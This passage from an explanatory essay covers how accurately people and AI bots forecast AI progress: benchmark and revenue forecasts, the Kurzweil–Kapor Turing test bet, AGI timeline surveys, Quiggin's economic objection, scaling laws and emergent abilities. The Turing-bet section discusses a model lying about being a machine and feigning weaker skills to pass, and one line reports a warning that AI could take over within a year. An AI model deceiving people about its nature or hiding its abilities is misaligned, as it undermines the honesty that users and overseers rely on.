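The forecasts weren't very accurate, and they missed in both directions. Prieto compared each one with a baseline that spreads its probability evenly over all the possible values, which scores zero. The AI forecasts on Metaculus averaged 0.70, well below the site's average of 2.17 for questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of them did worse than the baseline. Surprisingly, forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead. When the forecasts were too optimistic, they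 were usually far too optimistic, with the true value in the lowest tenth of the predicted range.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better at the end of 2024, after seeing two years of rapid progress in language models. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict AI's results for 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the result of a human expert.

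| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

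The forecasters correctly expected large gains on every benchmark. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for research and mathematics, somewhat too high for software and too low for computer use. Their one clear miss was Cybench, where the result was 20 points above the median forecast. Some participants had judged the tasks by how hard they looked, without checking how fast scores were rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people about hacking.

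The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The outdated starting figure given in the survey explains only part of the error. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Participants also overestimated public worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

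Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For four of the five benchmarks, between 76% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, which is about right. The figure was 70% for the fifth benchmark, Cybench, and only 58% for revenue.

The respondents were more enthusiastic about AI than the general public. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half.

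### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, but then underestimated AI in 2026. Her January forecast of time horizons looked too low by March. She also made ten forecasts about specific achievements. In each of five areas, she described one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. She graded these forecasts on August 13 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

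AI advanced in mathematics much faster than she had forecast. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the July olympiad, solving even the hardest problem. She had also forecast when AI would manage a harder task, writing a paper good enough for a leading journal. By August, AI had produced enough new mathematics that she considered this forecast beaten in spirit, although people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the whole paper.

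AI was much less advanced at everyday logistics than at mathematics. Cotra couldn't find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for twenty guests from start to finish, and thought that a wedding for a hundred was far out of reach. This was roughly what she had expected. Progress in video also matched her forecast, while progress in playing and designing games was a little ahead of it.

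She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but this is an impression from a small sample. Her probabilities imply about five successes out of ten by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace. She counted two clear successes and two probable ones. If both probable ones count, that is one more than expected, which is consistent with her estimate but could easily have happened by chance even if her predictions were accurate.

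Cotra notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In January, people whose opinions she respects told her that her forecasts were too optimistic.

### Why the errors differ

Exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for these errors. If it were the main cause, forecasters should have underestimated computing power most, because it has grown exponentially for decades, whereas benchmark scores usually stop at 100%. Instead, the Metaculus forecasters overestimated computing power, as Kurzweil did when he extended his own curve.

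A better explanation is that the things people forecast face different obstacles. A company can work directly on raising a benchmark score, which can rise very quickly once a model gets past the lower part of the scale. Faster supercomputers need factories, and carbon removal needs large machines and paying customers. This explanation fits revenue less well, since revenue also depends on customers. But AI companies sell software to people who already own a computer, so sales can grow almost as fast as demand.

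Forecasters do better when they start from measured trends. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, organised forecasts of AI's scores on MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who used his knowledge of machine learning, gave the most realistic ranges. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had become more hopeful that experts can forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives.

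Extending trends also worked for predicting AI's own skill at forecasting. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events. In Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had an average error of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, on a scale where always answering 50% gives 0.25. Extending the trend suggested that AI would catch up in about a year, while the statistician Nate Silver had guessed 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up.

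Trends can mislead forecasters too. Those who expected AI revenue to triple were extending a trend, and their forecast was too low because growth sped up. The Epoch AI reviewer's forecast for FrontierMath was too high. After o3 caused a jump in scores, he expected them to pass 50% in 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable, but they reached only 40.7%. He later concluded that he had read too much into that one jump.

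*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments about results 6 to 24 months away, to find out whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight. But people who agree about the near future can disagree about the distant one, because they may expect the same benchmark scores next year and differ over how much those scores matter. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to participants' views of the risks to humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later.

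### AI systems as forecasters

A forecasting bot is a program that gives a language model a question about the future, searches the news for relevant facts and prompts the model for a probability. Metaculus gives its own bots fixed instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each possible answer could come true. Many other bots query several models and combine the answers.

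A forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with others' scores on the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise, which would impress nobody. Metaculus therefore has bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. Its spring 2026 comparison covered the ten best bots and ten professionals on 99 questions about business, politics, science and other subjects. Metaculus chose those bots by their results on different questions, so it couldn't pick the ones that had happened to do well against the professionals.

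| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means the professionals gave roughly 22% more probability to what actually happened, and −0.26 means about 0.26% more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. Human professionals still held the top four places in the individual rankings and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

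The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four seasons and then nearly closed the gap. Anyone who extended the trend in mid-2025 would not have predicted this.

In early September 2026, two AI systems also took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. This is weaker evidence than the head-to-head comparison. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with a company that enters a bot. Answering many questions also helps a forecaster's ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, ahead of almost all of the 1,130 people, but was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, which is below the middle.

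The ForecastBench result also has weaknesses. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that forecasters see this price before they answer. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the price. A bot could therefore do very well on these questions by copying it.

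### Using AI to forecast AI

AI forecasters are fast and thorough. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. To answer one question, his company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He used to think human judgement would keep people ahead of AI, but now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

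Forecasting bots could help people forecast AI in particular. A government can't ask ten superforecasters to consider a thousand possible developments every week, but it could ask a bot. It could also ask the bot what would change its answer, such as a shortage of chips or a new training method. Bots are also suited to the tedious work of tracking scores, revenue and data-centre construction, which the people who misjudged Cybench had often skipped.

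The Metaculus questions, however, are settled within months, so they give little evidence about how well a bot would predict human-level AI, which has no past cases to count. Bots might even repeat the superforecasters' mistake of 2022. Metaculus instructs its bots to put extra weight on things staying as they are, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions about elections and car sales, but risky for a technology that has repeatedly changed faster than forecasters expected.

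Using more bots doesn't solve this. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. AI models can also disagree about what has already happened. When Cotra had two models help grade her forecasts, Anthropic's Fable rated it likely that AI had organised a child's birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while OpenAI's Sol rated it unlikely.

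Nobody knows how much better forecasts can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. The best human forecasters may already be close to the limit of how predictable world events are, in which case AI will level off at about their standard. Otherwise, AI will keep improving and become much better than they are. Even then, AI would be unusually hard for a bot to forecast, because the bot would have to predict systems more capable than itself, and every advance that made it a better forecaster would also change what it was forecasting.

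## What forecasters say about 2029 and 2045

Forecasts of human-level AI made since 2023 range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they have also answered different questions, and changing the wording can move the answer by decades. Only Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor gives exact wording for his 2029 prediction.

### The bet with Kapor

Kapor bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

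KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) contains the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a committee of three, or name someone to replace them, and together they choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three other people, the "human foils", whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages with each foil and with the computer for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions to pass:

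- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail. If the judges know that one of the four candidates is a machine and can only guess which, each has a 75% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 84%. Each session includes at least three such trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer has to pass, so the committee will have to decide. In a session of three trials, a perfect imitation would meet the first condition only 60% of the time if it had to pass all of them, but almost always if it had to pass just one.

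Kurzweil, the other committee members or the foundation can call a session early, but the final one takes place in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) based his case on what people learn from having bodies. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. But he argued that most human knowledge of sensations and feelings is tacit, meaning that nobody writes it down. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack it, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience.

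In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He expected AI systems with bodies to learn by dealing with people directly, and to observe a lot of human interaction online. He also admitted that an AI would have to defend a fictional life story, which is harder than defending a real one, even for a person.

Language models have weakened Kapor's argument. They can write convincingly about grief or sore feet without having either, so people must have put more of this knowledge into words than he assumed. But this doesn't show that they can stay convincing for two hours. Traders discussing Manifold's *AGI When?* mention an experiment in which participants took GPT-4.5, prompted to act like a person, for the real human 73% of the time. Those conversations lasted five minutes, and one trader who had tried the test thought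 the other participants weren't very sharp.

Kurzweil has not settled for an easy version of the Turing test. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a much weaker version. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

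### The odds on the bet

Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of being right in October 2025, based on 525 forecasters. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed a related market at 52% on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. By June 2026 the Manifold figure was 54%, with 985 traders.

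The Metaculus and Manifold figures from 2025 are only a month apart, so news about AI can't explain much of the gap. More likely, many Manifold traders doubt that an AI will pass the test, even if it is capable enough. One argued that "no one will ever train an AI to lie" well enough to pass, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. AI companies generally train their models to admit that they are machines. To pass, a model would also have to hide its strengths, for example by pretending to be slow at arithmetic and ignorant of most languages. On this view, Kurzweil would lose even if AI could match people at every useful task in 2029.

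Manifold's odds fit this explanation, because they barely moved between November 2025 and June 2026 while AI improved quickly. But the argument doesn't account for the rules, which let whoever calls a session provide any computer, not just one from a leading company. A small team could retrain a publicly downloadable model to imitate one invented person. The obstacle would be finding someone willing to pay for this, since the stake is only $20,000 and goes to charity.

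The bet could also end without a test. Kapor might concede because he thinks AI is clearly capable enough, or Kurzweil might concede because nobody has built a suitable AI to impersonate a human. One trader expected a concession to cause chaos on the prediction markets. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, pays out only if the foundation officially announces a winner. It stood at 60% in July 2025, so its traders didn't treat the official procedure as a serious barrier.

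Other forecasts for similar tests are hard to reconcile with these. In October 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 10, 2029. That implies little more than a 50% chance by the end of 2029, although the forecast for the bet on the same website was 85%. Only 175 people forecast the date, and they may have imagined stricter judges.

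In Manifold's *AGI When?* market, traders bet on the year in which an AI could pass a high-quality Turing test. The headline figure rose from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 in May 2026. It is an average, not a median, and the market counts every year after 2048 as 2049. For the average to be 2046, traders must put the chance of this happening by 2029 at 15% or less, yet traders in another market on the same website gave Kurzweil about a 54% chance. At least one of these markets was badly mispriced, and the average is more suspect because it suddenly moved 14 years later during a period of rapid progress.

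### Dates for general AI

A Turing test covers only conversation. Forecasts of general AI address more directly Kurzweil's broader claim that AI will do everything a person can, but their definitions of general AI differ.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. RAND's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers gave them before the first reasoning models appeared. The 2047 date was also never very firm, since the median had moved 13 years in a single year.

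The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent forecast, from an April and May survey of its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey defines general AI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

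The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047 under the same assumption. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

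| What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus, October 2025 | May 2029 |
| AI meets Metaculus's "weak" or "strong" definition of general AI | Metaculus, as reported by RAND in 2026 | about 2030 |
| AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
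| The same | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every job | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The dates in the table also differ because different people gave them at different times, but that can't explain the 69 years between the last two rows, which come from one survey. A job is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. The RAND review attributes the gap to adoption, because full automation also requires businesses to use the technology. But respondents were asked when automation would be feasible and told not to consider adoption. They probably pictured something different when they read "occupation" instead of "task". The review also notes that presenting the question differently can shift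 the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked and revised it.

None of these definitions quite matches Kurzweil's. The panel's is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but harder because AI has to beat very good professionals at an affordable price. A system that equalled the average office worker in 2029 would support Kurzweil's case but would not meet the panel's definition.

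The RAND review finds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Metaculus forecasts for general AI, for example, went from about 50 years away to about five. RAND considers the shift more convincing because different methods agree on it, but this agreement adds only limited support because the people using those methods follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. The review also concludes that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation with similar training and the same data still reach very different dates.

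The panel's near-term forecasts suggest that its long-term ones are too late. In the spring survey, the institute also asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. They expected AI to reach 80% success only on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 80% success on tasks of three hours and six minutes. If that length doubled every 131 days, it would reach eight hours in about six months. At the slower long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would do so in early 2027. But AI improves fastest in software, so if the experts are wrong here, they may be less wrong about other occupations.

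### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Readers misunderstood a widely quoted result from the same panel. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match for reality. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

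A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panel member might be certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and that 60% of the panel will pick moderate and 40% rapid. That person would answer 40% for rapid, despite seeing no chance that it will win the vote. Critics pointed this out, and in December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

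The scenario descriptions caused a second dispute. Even the slow scenario had AI handling half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers, so anyone who expected less had no separate option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, and that the panel could understand this. This reply is reasonable, but calling so much progress "slow" may still have encouraged people to expect more.

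The institute's question about general AI also depends on the panel's agreement. But the institute asks directly for a probability, so the 80% is a probability.

### People who think 2029 is too late

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He thinks AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year.

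*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar changes of mind and the views of many sceptics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went furthest of the people it describes, warning that AI systems might be able to take over within six to 12 months.

Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives forecasts from two researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even Erdil's estimate is high compared with that of the panel's experts, who implied about the same chance of a weaker kind of AI by 2039.

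These forecasts are better informed about recent progress than the spring survey, but they are not independent. Patel interviewed Christiano and hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil in the same month, and much of the shift in their dates followed one report about one company. If Anthropic's faster pace comes partly from a single jump in training methods, as nostalgebraist suggested, several of these forecasters will have moved their dates too far for the same reason.

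### Forecasts that come near the Singularity

Hardly anyone forecasts the Singularity as Kurzweil defines it. The surveys and prediction markets on general AI don't cover a billionfold increase in intelligence or people merging with machines.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered the closest question, estimating where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

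| Level in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

Only Level 10 resembles what Kurzweil describes. A chance of around one in ten by 2040 is low for an event he confidently expects by 2045, but remarkably high for such a large change. Over nine months, the average level forecast by people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The world could reach Level 10 without any brain implants, so Kurzweil could be wrong about how people change even then.

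In July 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave Kurzweil a 16% chance of living to see the singularity. That outcome depends on his health as much as on technology, and traders gave him only a 7% chance of reaching 100.

Others argue about whether the singularity has already happened. After Altman said in July 2026 that people were now in it, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that the university's experts disagreed with him, because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, also rejected the claim in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and added that nobody knows what the word means.

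### Quiggin and the economic objection

In October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin decided that his original review of *The Singularity Is Near* still applied, and reposted it as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). The subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a joke about predicted dates that never get closer. It fairly describes many AI predictions, but not Kurzweil's, because his date for human-level AI was once thirty years away and is now three years away.

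Quiggin's stronger point is that progress outside computing has been slow. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he thought recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Kurzweil's supporters reply that advanced AI will remove such obstacles, but they are assuming what is in dispute.

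He considers the part about demand most relevant today. In the original *Singularity draft review* (2005), he asked what happens to the economy as computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is ε and the price is p, spending is proportional to p^(1−ε).

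| Elasticity | Spending on computing after a thousandfold fall in price |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | one thirty-second as much |
| 0.9 | half as much |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 1.1 | twice as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much |

If elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. If it is well above one, computing takes up an increasing share of the economy, which then grows about as fast as computing does. Quiggin called this a "knife-edge" because growth continues as before only if elasticity is almost exactly one. The table suggests that the outcome is less sensitive to elasticity over twenty years, since any value from 0.9 to 1.1 changes spending by no more than a factor of two. In 2005 Quiggin was unconvinced by Kurzweil, but he wouldn't rule out explosive growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

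Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applied the argument to the AI boom in late November. Superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave most others much as they are. In the second case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second case slightly more plausible, but wrote that "no one can tell for sure".

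His objection applies much more to 2045 than to 2029. AI could match people at intellectual work while customers still had limited uses for it. But Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 depends on the world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, which will happen only if demand grows as prices fall.

Quiggin was responding to a debate about economic growth involving two economists who are far more optimistic about AI itself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest that 4% to 5% is more reasonable. Over 15 years, an economy growing at 4.5% a year would almost double, while one growing at the 30% that some people in the AI industry have predicted would grow about fiftyfold.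 Their forecast ends a few years before 2045, so Kurzweil could still be right too, but most of the transformation would have to happen in those last few years.

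## How far the behaviour of an AI system can be predicted

Someone who knew exactly when human-level AI would arrive still wouldn't know how it would behave. Developers can predict a language model's average error quite accurately before they train it. They are worse at predicting which abilities the model will have, and have sometimes been badly wrong about how a model would act in a new situation.

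### Average error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 50% adds an error of 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Researchers average these errors over text outside the model's training data. They often convert the average, L, into the model's perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

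A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this average from the model's size, data and computing power. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connection strengths in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The first term, 1.69, is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

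| Connection strengths | Training tokens | Predicted error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.68 | 14.6 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 8.9 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |

Each row represents about a hundred times as much computing as the one above it, and each drop in error is about half the previous one. Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final error using a formula of this kind, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

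Such formulas extrapolate well partly because the error is an average over many small skills. *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) describes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracies at grammar and other skills. If a model suddenly learns to add, the sum barely changes, because very little text depends on addition. The error also isn't scored as pass or fail, so even a tiny improvement lowers it.

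Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones sometimes break down. A formula that fits the data well can still be wrong about the minimum possible error. When researchers from Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they estimated this minimum at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two formulas give similar results for models of the sizes tested, but for the largest model in the table, the older formula predicts an error below 1.82.

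A scaling law also predicts error from what goes into a model, not from the date. In November 2026, OpenAI published the errors of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted this acceleration. A scaling law could hold throughout such a change, because it doesn't predict when a company will build larger models or find better ways to train them. The change may be smaller than it looks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured the error. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI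 admits its sample of code is small.

### Particular abilities

A model's average error doesn't show what the model can do. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion connection strengths added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. The average error fell smoothly over the same range, with no sign that the models would become able to add at that size. Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable gains encourage companies to build larger models, which then turn out to have unplanned abilities, some of them harmful.

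Jason Wei and colleagues named such abilities "emergent" the same year in *Emergent abilities of large language models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody can predict it by extending the smaller models' results. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes the typical graph, in which performance stays trivial over a wide range of computing power and then rises sharply.

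Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that scoring rules create most of these jumps. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When addition was scored with a different measure, models improved gradually and predictably, according to Nautilus' *How quickly do large language models learn unexpected skills*.

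For example, suppose that a model has to get all ten steps of a task right, that its chance of success is the same for each step, and that each new model is ten percentage points more accurate per step than the last.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of completing all ten | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

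If a tester gave each model 100 of these tasks and counted only complete successes, the first two models would probably each score at most one. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly in the last two. A tester who scored each step separately would have seen improvement in a straight line from the first model onward, and could have forecast the rise in complete successes.

Even then, a small error in the estimated accuracy per step would cause a large error in the forecast. If the tester expected 95% accuracy per step from the fifth model but it reached 90%, the predicted success rate would be 60% and the actual rate 35%. The tester also has to know the steps. That is easy for addition, but nobody has a list of the steps in finding a new proof or persuading a stranger.

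Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain which measures will show a jump, or when, so the abilities "are still unpredictable". Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that a measure that gives partial credit may show smooth improvement but doesn't think this debunks emergence, because he thinks the right answer is what matters in arithmetic. Both sides have a point. The leap is real for anyone who wants to use the model, since one wrong step can make a whole tax return wrong, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that people can sometimes see the leap coming if they measure partial success.

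Some jumps may also come from a sudden change inside the model. In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, vatsal0 (2026) argues that abilities appear abruptly and at random moments in training because it is hard for a model to learn which earlier tokens to concentrate on. If that is right, partial credit would not always give advance warning. But this is one blogger's explanation, and it concerns when an ability appears during training, which matters less to most people than whether the finished model has it.

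### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Researchers have since developed ways to predict how a model will perform on new tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues scored about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much attention, reasoning or specialist knowledge each question requires. They compared these scores with a model's successes and failures to build a profile of its abilities. The method can use this profile and a new question's scores to predict whether the model will answer correctly, and it was right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o.

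This method predicts an existing model's results on new questions. Predicting a future model's results requires an estimate of how its abilities will grow. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index can both supply that estimate, and Genewein and colleagues consider the index's method a sound basis for extrapolation.

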